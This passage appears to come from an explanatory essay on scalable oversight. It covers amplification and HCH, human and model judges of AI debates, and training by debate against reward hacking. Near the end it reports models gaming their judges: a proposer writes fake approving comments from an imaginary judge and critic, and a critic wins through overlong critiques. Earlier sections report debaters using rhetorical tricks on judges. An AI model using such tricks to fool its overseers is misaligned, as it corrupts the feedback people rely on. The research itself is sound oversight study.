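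That comparison is unfair to the relay because the players spread themselves across too many problems. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five people, so many attempts ended before anybody could have finished. Goldhaber and Evans didn't run a proper comparison, and they conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay.

The failures are more informative than the score. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes spending his whole ten minutes reading. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, 41 people worked in succession on one problem, and a single wrong line of code remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes, which is the same trouble the manager has with page 19.

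The relay was an imperfect test of amplification because players inherited a half-finished job rather than a small question with a clear answer. Another Ought experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), came closer. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from short quotations, and another expert picked quotations that undermined each step. Each judge saw one step, with at most a few hundred characters of text, while a whole review might run to 5,000. The system accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

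Ought analyzed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With one level of argument, the system classified 65% of the claims correctly, and with two levels, 69%. The two-level system accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

Even these modest figures overstate how well the method worked, because the researchers chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. With other reasonable settings, accuracy fell as low as 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. The researchers also couldn't show that two levels were better than one. That result is more worrying because amplification depends on adding levels, although two levels may be too few for a difference to appear.

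Ought examined the mistakes under a setting that accepted nine false claims. In eight of them, judges failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", so a judge who had only those words could reasonably picture teenagers. The review made clear that they were adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence was too scattered for a short quotation to convey. The same setting rejected 12 true claims, often because a critic had implied something over two paragraphs without stating it.

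The payment question could go wrong in the same way. If nobody asks what happens when two requests arrive together, all the answers people collect can be correct and the conclusion still false. Someone checking each answer wouldn't see the mistake, because it is a question left out when the problem was split.

### How small errors multiply

Suppose an answer is right only if every step beneath it is right, and people make mistakes independently. If each question splits into three parts, the chance that the whole tree is correct falls quickly as the tree gets deeper.

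| Levels of splitting | Questions | 95% reliable steps | 99% reliable steps | 99.9% reliable steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 51% | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 40 | 13% | 67% | 96% |
| 4 | 121 | 0.2% | 30% | 89% |

Ought's results look much like this. Its two-level arguments averaged 4.2 steps, and half of the true claims passed in the setting it used to study mistakes. Judges who accepted each valid step 85% of the time would produce about that pass rate. That is a good rate for someone who has read only a few sentences, but at that rate a ten-step argument would pass only a fifth of the time.

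In real questions, one mistake need not make the final answer wrong. A comparison of two transit plans can still pick the better one if somebody misjudges the cost of one station, and people who combine answers can notice when two of them conflict. Repetition also helps. If three people independently answer each question with 95% reliability and the majority decides, reliability rises to about 99.3%, and a tree of 40 questions gives the right answer 75% of the time instead of 13%. This triples the work, which is manageable if copies of a model do it.

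But voting removes only mistakes that differ from one voter to the next. In Ought's experiment, judges' average confidence was above 50% for most steps, even those that supported false claims, so a majority would often have accepted them. Ought got fewer false acceptances by using the more skeptical judgments instead of the average. Copies of one model are likely to share even more mistakes than a group of strangers. If three copies all forget about simultaneous requests, their agreement will make a wrong answer look more reliable.

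Amplification also makes errors hard to trace. If somebody later discovers that the software does charge people twice, any of the 13 steps could be responsible, and the trained model has no record of them. Developers can correct that one answer, but they won't know which way of splitting or answering questions to change.

### Would an organization of copies work?

Many people who have worked in companies doubt that thinking divides this neatly. A team of ten often designs a better product than any member could alone, but its members constantly explain things to each other until they understand much of the same material. Replacing them with a hundred people who each have a tenth of the time would probably wreck the project. The best response to a flaw in payment code may be to change what the firm promises its customers, and nobody who sees only the code will suggest that. Similarly, a business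 owner who also knew the law would usually write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together.

Defenders reply that a tree of copies avoids many of the problems that make organizations inefficient. The copies have the same goal, so none gains by hiding bad news. They cost little, so a developer can add as many coordinators as the work needs. If one copy finds a good way to take notes or divide a problem, training can give it to all of them, whereas a company has to teach each employee. Christiano and colleagues add that the collaboration doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model can learn from the difference and the cycle can continue.

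The critics fairly answer that office politics can't fully explain why organizations struggle, because startups with twenty well-meaning employees still have plenty of trouble coordinating. Organizations also tend to work less well as they grow, which is a reason to doubt that one with billions of members would succeed. The defenders' other points are stronger. Nobody has ever run a company whose employees were identical and shared everything they learned, and the relay players were mostly strangers with no agreed method.

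However, the 10% argument holds only if the group outperforms the single copy at every stage of training and on every kind of question that the final answer depends on. Once the way people split a question leads to an answer no better than the model's own, the model has nothing more to learn from them. That failure would be fairly safe, since the model would only stop improving. It would still matter commercially, because developers would be tempted to switch to another training method that kept producing better models.

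Factories and markets show that people can divide some work extremely well, usually where somebody has already worked out what one part must supply to the next. The programs in the 2018 experiments had the same advantage. Amplification therefore looks most promising for questions that people already know how to split, such as checking a long calculation. Software is partly like this, since programmers write it in separate pieces, but somebody looking at one piece at a time would miss a double charge that occurs only when two requests coincide.

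### Bad ideas inside HCH

Although the people in HCH don't compete, their answers still compete to be repeated. A copy of Hugh far down the tree might ignore his question about a database and write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is gripping enough, the copy above passes it on, and so does the next. Whether it reaches the top depends on how much people want to repeat it, which depends only partly on whether it is true.

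Large trees make this more likely. Suppose one answer in 100,000 contains a falsehood that nearly everybody would repeat. A tree with ten levels of three-way splits would contain about one such falsehood. A tree with twenty levels would contain around 52,000, and when several reached the same copy, he would pass on whichever seemed most important to him. The falsehood that reached the top would be the most persuasive of thousands, even though every copy meant well. This resembles Dai's account of how norms decay, except that Dai worried about removing competition, and here unintended competition among falsehoods causes the harm.

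Developers could limit this by restricting answers. A copy who may reply only "yes", "no" or "unclear" to a question about one function can't pass on an urgent message, but he also can't report a serious security hole he notices. Copies who know about the danger could watch for it, and on some subjects they could run tests. Running the software would soon expose a false claim about how it behaves, but a claim about what people ought to value can't be tested this way and might reach the top of the hierarchy.

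Christiano's more ambitious answer is universality. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works even though people fundamentally can't understand it. He calls a question-answering system "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. If HCH had this property, it would have all the information available to the source of a persuasive message, including why the source produced it, and so would have the information it needed to detect a trick.

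Christiano believes that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has this property. Defining the property doesn't show that HCH has it. One difficult case is a source that is often right but can't explain why, such as a mathematician with good hunches. HCH could check how often her hunches had been correct and trust them accordingly. But a system that told the truth only until people relied on it would have an equally good record, and HCH could distinguish it from the mathematician only by understanding its internal workings.

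### Every branch or only the disputed one

In the idealized analysis, amplification and debate can both solve every problem in PSPACE, so this analysis gives no reason to prefer either. But amplification needs good answers on every branch of the tree of questions, while a debate follows only the branch on which the debaters disagree.

| Levels of three-way splits | Questions in the whole tree | Questions on one disputed path |
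|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 3 |
| 5 | 364 | 6 |
| 10 | 88,573 | 11 |

Humans don't do all the work counted in the middle column. Training expands the tree one level at a time, and the model answers the parts from what it has already learned, so nobody works through all 88,573 questions. But the model must be accurate on every kind of question in the tree. In a debate, only the judge's mistakes on the disputed path matter, though a dishonest debater may be able to choose that path.

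The larger difference is that a debater has a rival with a reason to search all thirty pages for mistakes, while in amplification the copy that answers the question about simultaneous requests has no opponent. If that copy is wrong, the person above it sees three plausible answers with no sign of which to doubt. Random checks would help as little as they do against obfuscated arguments.

A debate might waste a suspicion that nobody can trace to a particular page, but amplification can use it, because a copy in the tree can answer that it is unsure and the person above can take that doubt into account. No copy gains by building an obfuscated argument either, because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, an independent copy answers each part, whereas in a debate the answers come from someone defending a position on the main question.

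That advantage depends on training the model to imitate. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would instead have the person and the copies score the model's answers, and train the model to earn high scores. The person and the copies would be the judge, so judge hacking would be possible again. The person would have little chance of noticing it with only ten minutes for each judgment.

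## Human judges of AI debates, alone and in panels

In both debate and amplification, the final answer depends on what a person can judge in a few minutes. The theorems about debate assume that the judge makes no mistakes, but real judges are often in a hurry and have opinions before the debate starts. Since 2022, several research groups have shown people debates on questions with known answers and counted how often they chose the right side.

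The share of judges who are right after a debate doesn't show on its own whether the debate helped. If 60% are right afterward, 60% may have been right before. Even if the debate did help, a single model might have helped just as much by explaining its answer, and the judge would have had less to read.

### Stories the judges could not read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters read the whole text, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. This setup imitates a shortage of time better than a shortage of skill, because most judges could have answered the questions themselves if they had had time to read the text.

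In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, giving each side only one or two turns. The arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy when skilled people argued, but not when OpenAI's GPT-4 did. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between models helped both human and model judges, and that optimizing the debaters to be more persuasive made judges more accurate. Letting the judge question the debaters made no further difference.

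Better debaters may explain why the later results were more encouraging. But the three groups also used different rules, so comparing their results can't show what caused the difference.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), tested debate with and without a hidden text on nine tasks of 128 questions each. All the judges were models. In some tasks, only the debaters could read an article. In others, including mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and the debaters' only advantage was that they were usually a stronger model.

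Judges who could not see the article were more accurate after a debate than when they answered alone, though not more accurate than judges who could read it. On most of the other tasks, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none. The gains on QuALITY may therefore have come largely from the quotations. Software confirmed that each quoted passage appeared in the article, so the debaters gave judges true evidence they could not otherwise get.

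A rival model does much the same for the manager when it quotes page 19 of the payment analysis. But deciding whether that page is wrong is more like the tasks without a hidden text, where the results are less encouraging.

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues admit that consultancy was probably easy to beat, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. They also ran versions in which the model argued for the answer it had chosen itself. In consultancy, the judge was equally likely to agree with the model whether its answer was right or wrong. In debate, the judge agreed slightly less often when the model was right and much less often when it was wrong. This matters to developers who use the verdicts as rewards, because consultancy would be as likely to reward a wrong answer as a right one.

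Stronger debaters also led to modestly more accurate verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their model judges would have done better if trained to judge debates, since developers mostly train models to answer questions. People have much more practice at listening to arguments, so results from model judges may not apply to human judges.

### Six hundred words on an unfamiliar subject

Carro and colleagues tested human judges with 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. Each question offers a true statement and a false one. In one, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

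Participants first chose between two broader statements, for example about whether anyone had ever built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers wanted about half of them to start with the right general belief, so they randomly removed some participants from any side that was too large. This let them measure the harm a debate does as well as the good. If nearly everyone started out wrong, any procedure that made people change their minds would seem to help.

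Next, participants chose between the two specific statements, rated their confidence, either read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge could read the whole debate in two or three minutes. Two further groups read debates and then discussed them, and the table shows their answers from just before the discussion.

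| What people saw | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

Carro and colleagues emphasize the second row, where accuracy rose by 16 points. The p-value, corrected for the number of tests they ran, was .028. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the treatment had no effect.) In consultancy, accuracy fell slightly, with a p-value of 1.0. More of the consultant's listeners changed their minds (34 of 80) than people who read a debate (23 of 92). But the consultant's listeners switched from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, as one would expect when the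 consultant defends a false statement half the time. Their average confidence also rose, from 57 to 73 out of 100.

These figures don't establish that debate beats consultancy. One change was significant and the other wasn't, but that doesn't show that the two changes differ significantly, and Carro and colleagues report no test of the difference for human judges. The final accuracies were 57.6% and 48.8%, a gap that groups of this size would often show by chance. The gap in improvement is larger, at about 19 points, and a rough calculation gives it a p-value of about .03 before any correction. But the debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve.

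The people in the last two rows had also read debates and had not yet spoken to anyone, so their results can be included too. Accuracy rose by 11 points in one group and 4 in the other, and neither change was significant after correction. Across all 324 readers, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people correcting a mistake and 25 giving up a right answer. Chance would very rarely produce a split that uneven, so the debates probably did help, but ten points is a better estimate of the gain than sixteen. With everyone included, debate's advantage over consultancy in improving accuracy shrinks to about 13 points, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

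At 59% correct, the manager would do not much better than a coin flip and would still approve a good deal of faulty software. The debates helped most where people had started with the wrong general belief. In the second row, the share who were correct rose from 20% to 44%, though most were still wrong. With only 45 people in this group, the improvement wasn't statistically significant after correction.

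The most confident judges were more likely to be right. About 61% of people who read a debate alone, or before discussing it with others, were right. Among the little over a quarter of them who rated their confidence at 85 or higher, 75% were right. An organization could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to somebody with more time, much as the manager could with a well-calibrated model's answers.

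Another group of 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same development. Someone who learns from a debate that supersonic airliners existed, for example, should also do better on a question about an accident involving one. This group was right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than chance. They were about as accurate as people who answered the question they had read about, but the true difference could plausibly be as large as 13 or 15 points in either direction. The experiment was too small to show whether learning carried over.

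The study has other limits. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no outside expert checked them. They report 507 participants, but the counts for each condition add up to 493. The questions are hard only because people don't know the facts, so nobody had to follow the long chains of reasoning where obfuscated arguments cause trouble.

### Why the model judges gained less

Carro and colleagues also had models weaker than the debaters judge the debates. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, which was just significant. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which was not quite significant, and it fell by a similar amount after consultancy. Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72% to 48%, mainly because it tended to pick whichever argument it read first. It was right 68% of the time when the true side came first and 27% when that side came second.

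Most of these models had probably come across the facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate. The researchers therefore told some judges to hold a particular general belief, true for half of them and false for the other half. Debate then pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whatever it had been told. Copies with the false belief fell from 13% correct to 8%. Debate had the opposite effect on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 4% to 20% correct when it started with the false belief. But the researchers also told the judges to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. A model that keeps its assigned belief may be giving more weight to one instruction than to the other, which is different from a person's reluctance to give up something she believes.

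Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. This would explain the gains on QuALITY, the weaker results without a hidden text, and the difference between people and models here. It remains a guess, because people and models differ in many other ways and nobody varied only the judges' knowledge.

### Voting and talking

If one judge is right 59% of the time, an obvious remedy is to ask several. When three judges make their mistakes independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

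$$p^2(3-2p).$$

If three independent judges are each right 59% of the time ($p=0.59$), their majority vote is right about 63% of the time. The manager's firm would use three people's time to gain four percentage points. When each judge is right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. People who began with the wrong general belief were right about 44% of the time after a debate, and a majority of three such people would be right 41% of the time.

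Carro and colleagues got almost exactly these results. They took people who had read the same debate and sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both increases had a p-value of .028. In groups where most members had started with the wrong general belief, the majority verdict was right only 41.7% of the time.

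Confidence-weighted voting had the highest final accuracy of any method tested with people. The 20-point rise compares the same groups before and after they read a debate, so most of it comes from the debate rather than the voting. The weighting made a difference of two groups out of 72, both before and after the debate.

Discussion with other people did not improve accuracy. The 127 participants in the third row of the table met in online chat rooms, usually with two or three others and a coordinator who kept the discussion going for three to ten minutes. Six of them moved from the wrong answer to the right one and seven moved the other way, leaving accuracy at 62.2%. The participants' average confidence still rose from 66 to 71. In the fourth group, each person talked with two models arguing for opposite sides, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not statistically significant.

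This seems to conflict with the forecasting tournament, where teams that talked did better than people working alone. But the forecasters had hours or weeks, looked things up and shared news articles. Carro and colleagues' judges had all read the same short debate and weren't allowed to consult anything else, so they had little to tell each other. The result suggests that a firm shouldn't pay three reviewers to discuss a document if none of them knows anything the others don't.

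Carro and colleagues' results don't show that voting is better than discussion. After the discussions, 62.2% of individuals were right, while the majority was right in 62.5% of the voting groups. These figures are almost the same and measure slightly different things, and the researchers don't test the difference. Voting takes less of people's time, though, which may be reason enough to prefer it.

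Panels of models allow a better comparison. In three-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4, some copies held the true general belief and others the false one. These panels were significantly more accurate after weighted voting (55.3%) than after free discussion (50.0%). When the rules required agreement, accuracy fell to 44.0%, significantly lower than with any other method. Part of that drop occurred because the 4.1% of panels that never agreed were scored as wrong.

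The discussions went badly because judges tended to join the majority whether or not it was right. When panels had to agree, about 54% of the judges in a minority changed their answers, compared with 5% of those in a majority. The next table shows how often minority judges changed their answers when panels didn't have to agree.

| Panel | Minority judges with the true belief who gave way | Minority judges with the false belief who gave way |
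|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, minority judges who were right gave up their position more easily than those who were wrong, even though they had been more confident. If reliable, this pattern would count against the premise that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, but the evidence for it is weak. In three-member panels, the difference between the two kinds of minority was not significant, and an analysis that accounted for confidence gave a p-value of .028 before correction and .22 after. These judges were also copies of one model, with beliefs assigned by the researchers. No similar pattern appeared among human judges, and discussion did not change their accuracy.

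The reversal in the mixed panels is better supported, at least with seven members, where discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels combined several models and also gave each judge an invented personality, so either difference might explain the improvement. Seven copies of one model were no more accurate than three, which fits the earlier worry that copies in an amplification tree would all forget about simultaneous requests.

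### Debaters who use rhetorical tricks

Carro and colleagues' debaters tried to persuade, but nobody told them to exploit particular weaknesses in human judgment. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave their debaters such instructions. The study used four short detective stories, each with a known culprit. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side described the scene, made its case, then replied to the other. The debaters could interpret the evidence in the story but not invent any.

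The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four tricks. The debater either kept returning to the facts it had presented first so that they framed everything afterwards (known as anchoring), relied on a logical fallacy such as a false dilemma, used technical or legal jargon, or said the same thing at much greater length. The researchers gave the tricks to the correct side in some debates and the incorrect side in others, so they could separate the effect of the trick from that of the truth. With four stories, this produced 64 altered debates and 4 originals.

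Each of 369 people judged one debate and received an extra 50 cents for naming the real culprit. They chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when that side used a trick and 49.7% of the time when its opponent did. A trick therefore gave an average advantage of half that difference, or 8.6 points (95% CI 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). Individually, the four tricks gave advantages of between 7 and 11 points, but none of these was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show which of them work.

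In the original debates, where neither side used a trick, people chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. If that figure is accurate, tricks helped the second speaker a great deal but didn't help the first, a difference the average doesn't show. Only 72 people read the original debates, so the figure may be too high by chance.

Two features of the design make it hard to say what the 8.6 points imply for real debates. First, Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the trick and moved none away. Otherwise they generated a new version, so people saw only tricks that had already worked on a model. Second, they left the opponent's speeches unchanged. If one side began to argue from a false dilemma, the other side never pointed it out, because it was still answering the original argument. In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed,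 exposing such tricks is the opponent's job. The study shows that judges don't reliably see through tricks on their own, but it didn't test whether they would ignore an opponent who explained the trick.

About half of the judges named the right culprit, with or without tricks, which is no better than chance. Nobody answered without reading a debate, so this doesn't show whether the debates helped. Accuracy varied a great deal between stories. Among judges who explained their choice, 72% were right about a missing quarterback and 29% about a missing briefcase.

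In a story about a stolen necklace, the important clue was the marks that pointed heels leave in a thick carpet. Of the people who relied on physical evidence, 29 out of 34 named the thief. Only 4 of the other 16 did, and many of those who answered wrongly had focused on a colonel whose baggy suit had large pockets. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might help, but in two of the stories hardly anyone mentioned any.

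Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to a preference for whoever speaks first. But the true side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two, so judges may have done better on the first pair because those stories were easier.

Unlike Carro and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, so giving their votes extra weight would not have made a panel more accurate. The two studies differ in their subjects, rules and debate length, any of which might explain the disagreement. Until the reason is known, an organization would need to check that confidence predicts accuracy on its own kind of question before relying on it.

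Experience didn't help either. People who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who said they knew little about them, a difference that just reached statistical significance. Practice at judging debates made no clear difference. An organization that wants good judges would probably have to score them on past cases, as the forecasting tournament did, instead of asking about their experience.

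Few people could tell when a debater was using a trick. Asked after giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read an altered debate said they had noticed bias, but so did 49% of those who had read an original. Only 30% correctly named the side using the trick. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognizing the trick may have protected them, but because the question came after the verdict, they may instead have been readier to see bias in a side they had already rejected.

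### Searching for arguments that fool the judge

Four familiar tricks gave an advantage of 8.6 points, and a much more capable debater might find more effective ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, thinks that human judgment would fail completely. He imagines an AI that writes sentences, which a person rates from 1 to 100 for how good and useful they seem. He grants that the AI wants only a high rating for its next sentence and doesn't try to seize control of the ratings. But he argues that if it searches hard enough for sentences that people rate highly, it will learn to break the person rating them.

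He argues that people's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones developed among other people who were trying to persuade them. It should therefore be about strong enough to cope with human persuaders, and there is no reason to expect it to withstand anything much stronger.

The rest of the argument is statistical. Let $V$ be how good an argument really is and $D$ the judge's error, so that she gives it a score of $U=V+D$. If $V$ and $D$ are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, the expected quality of an argument with score $u$ is

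$$E[V\mid U=u]=u\,\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_D^2},$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_D^2$ are the variances of quality and error. If both variances are 1, an argument that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5, and the other half of its score is error. If the variance of the errors is 10, an argument that scores 11 has an expected quality of only 1.

In this simple case, the highest-scoring arguments are still better than average, though not as good as they look. Yudkowsky worries that real errors are less regular. People may enormously overrate a few unusual arguments, and a search for high scores will select those arguments.

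Suppose one possible argument in a million exploits some quirk of the human mind and convinces nearly everyone, whether or not it is true. A debater who considers ten arguments has a one in 100,000 chance of finding one, while a debater who considers ten million will almost certainly find several. Experiments with the first debater would not show what the second could do, and the judge might not understand the trick even after someone pointed it out.

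Yudkowsky's example has only one AI, so it resembles consultancy more than debate. In a debate, an equally capable opponent tries to expose the trick. This helps if the judge finds the explanation more convincing than the trick. But the opponent's goal is also to win, so if tricks work better than explanations, it will look for tricks too.

Another critic made a related point about Go, the game that Irving and colleagues used as a model. People can trust a Go program's search because they know exactly what counts as winning, whereas winning an argument depends on how people happen to react. Developers could try to correct people's weaknesses as judges before the search begins, but then the AI's safety would depend mostly on that correction.

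One supporter of debate accepted nearly all of Yudkowsky's argument but still favored the method. He thought debate would let people evaluate more complicated arguments than they otherwise could, and hoped it would fail only after it had helped researchers find something better. He also suggested that people would be harder to fool if they judged one small step at a time without seeing the rest, as they might with a mathematical proof, where a single line of algebra offers little room for manipulation. But many arguments can't be divided so easily into separate steps, as Ought found when its judges missed what a film review implied across two paragraphs.

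Searching so hard may also be unnecessary. Thousands of copies of a model that argues about as well as a capable person could do a great deal of useful work. Yudkowsky's answer, originally about amplification, is that such a model is harder to build than it sounds. To imitate a person exactly, a model needs all of that person's abilities plus the ability to imitate, just as a person needs pencil and paper to imitate a pocket calculator. Training that rewards persuasion also won't stop at the human level just because the developers want it to.

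The experiments with human judges provide little evidence about very strong search, because none of them used it. Carro and colleagues' debaters wrote their speeches from a prompt and never learned how anyone voted. They argued for statements the researchers had chosen, so they couldn't look for the false claims that people find easiest to believe. Liu and colleagues searched a little by rewriting debates until one of six models changed its verdict. Even this was enough to shift people's judgments, although the opponent couldn't reply. A model in training is rewarded for every verdict it wins, over many thousands of debates, and searches far more thoroughly.

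Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, and Kenton and colleagues found a weaker trend in the same direction. This is evidence against a simple version of the objection, in which every gain in persuasive skill makes the judge worse, but not against Yudkowsky's version, because he expects ratings to be a decent guide until the search is strong enough to find where they fail. To test his version, researchers would have to keep the same judges and let the debaters search harder until accuracy stopped rising or the researchers ran out of computing power.

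A debater can sometimes get around the judge's weaknesses by running a test. The supporter who answered Yudkowsky also pointed out that people argued for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics until they began to test their predictions. The manager's rival model could send two requests, a few milliseconds apart, to a test copy of the payment software and show her two charges on one card, instead of describing the problem. She would still have to trust that the test was fair, but she would not have to judge who had argued better. No such test exists for whether the firm should enter a new market, or for the questions about values that Christiano and Dai were discussing.

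## Training models by debate or on checked answers

Unlike a model in training, the debaters in the experiments with human judges didn't learn from the verdicts. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The team compared three ways of training the same model, rewarding it for convincing a judge, for convincing a judge while a rival criticized its work, or for matching known answers. The main experiment used no human judges.

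Earlier attempts to train debaters had the narrower aim of making judges more accurate. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan trained models to debate questions about the QuALITY texts and found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first such gain in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Both projects assigned the sides, so a debater had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Such results can show that training makes debates more useful to a judge, but not that it makes a model's own answers more accurate, because the model doesn't choose what to defend.

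### Three rewards for the same model

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems like those in a difficult high-school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. Working alone, the judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems, which were held out from training. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

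When the judge worked alone, it read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favor. In the debates, the same model also played the critic, which wrote a short attack on the solution before the judge voted and received the remaining share as its reward. With checked answers, a program compared the proposer's final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't.

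| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Checked answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The claim that debate recovers about 45% of the gap comes from dividing its gain over the judge alone by the gain from checked answers:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 0.45.$$

This percentage is uncertain because it depends on a single run with checked answers. If that run's true accuracy were 75.9%, the low end of its estimated range, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate really had the higher peak, but they admit this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

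Training on checked answers still gave the best result, and Kenton and colleagues say that anyone who has such answers should use them. They withheld these answers from the other two methods to imitate tasks where nobody has them. Debate also took longer to reach its peak. Half of each batch trained the critic, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable while both players were changing.

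A weakness of training on checked answers is that it needs many of them. The model did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones, and it did worse on new ones when the researchers kept only a fifth of the training problems. Learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same blind spots on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

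### Knowing when to stop

The two-point difference matters less than what happened after the peak. With the judge alone, the proposer's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but with debate its accuracy stayed near the peak. The researchers could find the peaks only because they had the correct answers. Without them, a developer training a model to do open-ended research would see the reward rising and have no reason to stop, so the developer couldn't count on reaching the 72.6% in the table.

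To follow the judge's performance, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

As an invented example, suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 630 of those and 60 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.69. Later in training, the proposer still gives 700 correct answers but is more convincing, so the judge accepts 690 correct answers and 270 wrong ones. The share of answers accepted, which is roughly the reward, rises from 69% to 96%, while the coefficient falls to 0.20. In the real experiment, the coefficient fell steadily with the judge alone and stayed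 stable for much longer with debate.

The transcripts show that the proposer fooled the judge by writing comments in its solutions as if it were the judge or the critic. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, nine letters arrive in order during the day, each going on top of a pile, and a secretary always types the top letter. By lunchtime she has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible orders in which she types the remaining letters after lunch. The proposer's answer, $2^7=128$, counted only the orders in which she types letter 9 first. But she might have typed it before lunch, or it might arrive after she has gone back to the older letters. If $k$ of the first seven letters are still waiting, there are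 $k+2$ possibilities for letter 9, and summing over all the cases gives the correct total of 704. The proposer's response also included approving remarks from an imaginary critic and an imaginary judge, such as "Correct. Easy win.", and the real judge accepted the answer.

Developers could also guard against a collapse by having experts check a small sample of answers during training. With 200 checked answers, the estimate of the model's accuracy would have a standard error of about three percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large drop but not to locate a peak only two points high. For some of the most important tasks, there may also be no experts who can tell which answers are right.

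### The critic learns to fool the judge too

At first, Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of the critic's critiques. The critiques grew much longer, the critic began to win on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge gave long critiques too much weight. A critic that always wins also keeps the proposer from learning to prefer right solutions, because right and wrong ones both get no reward.

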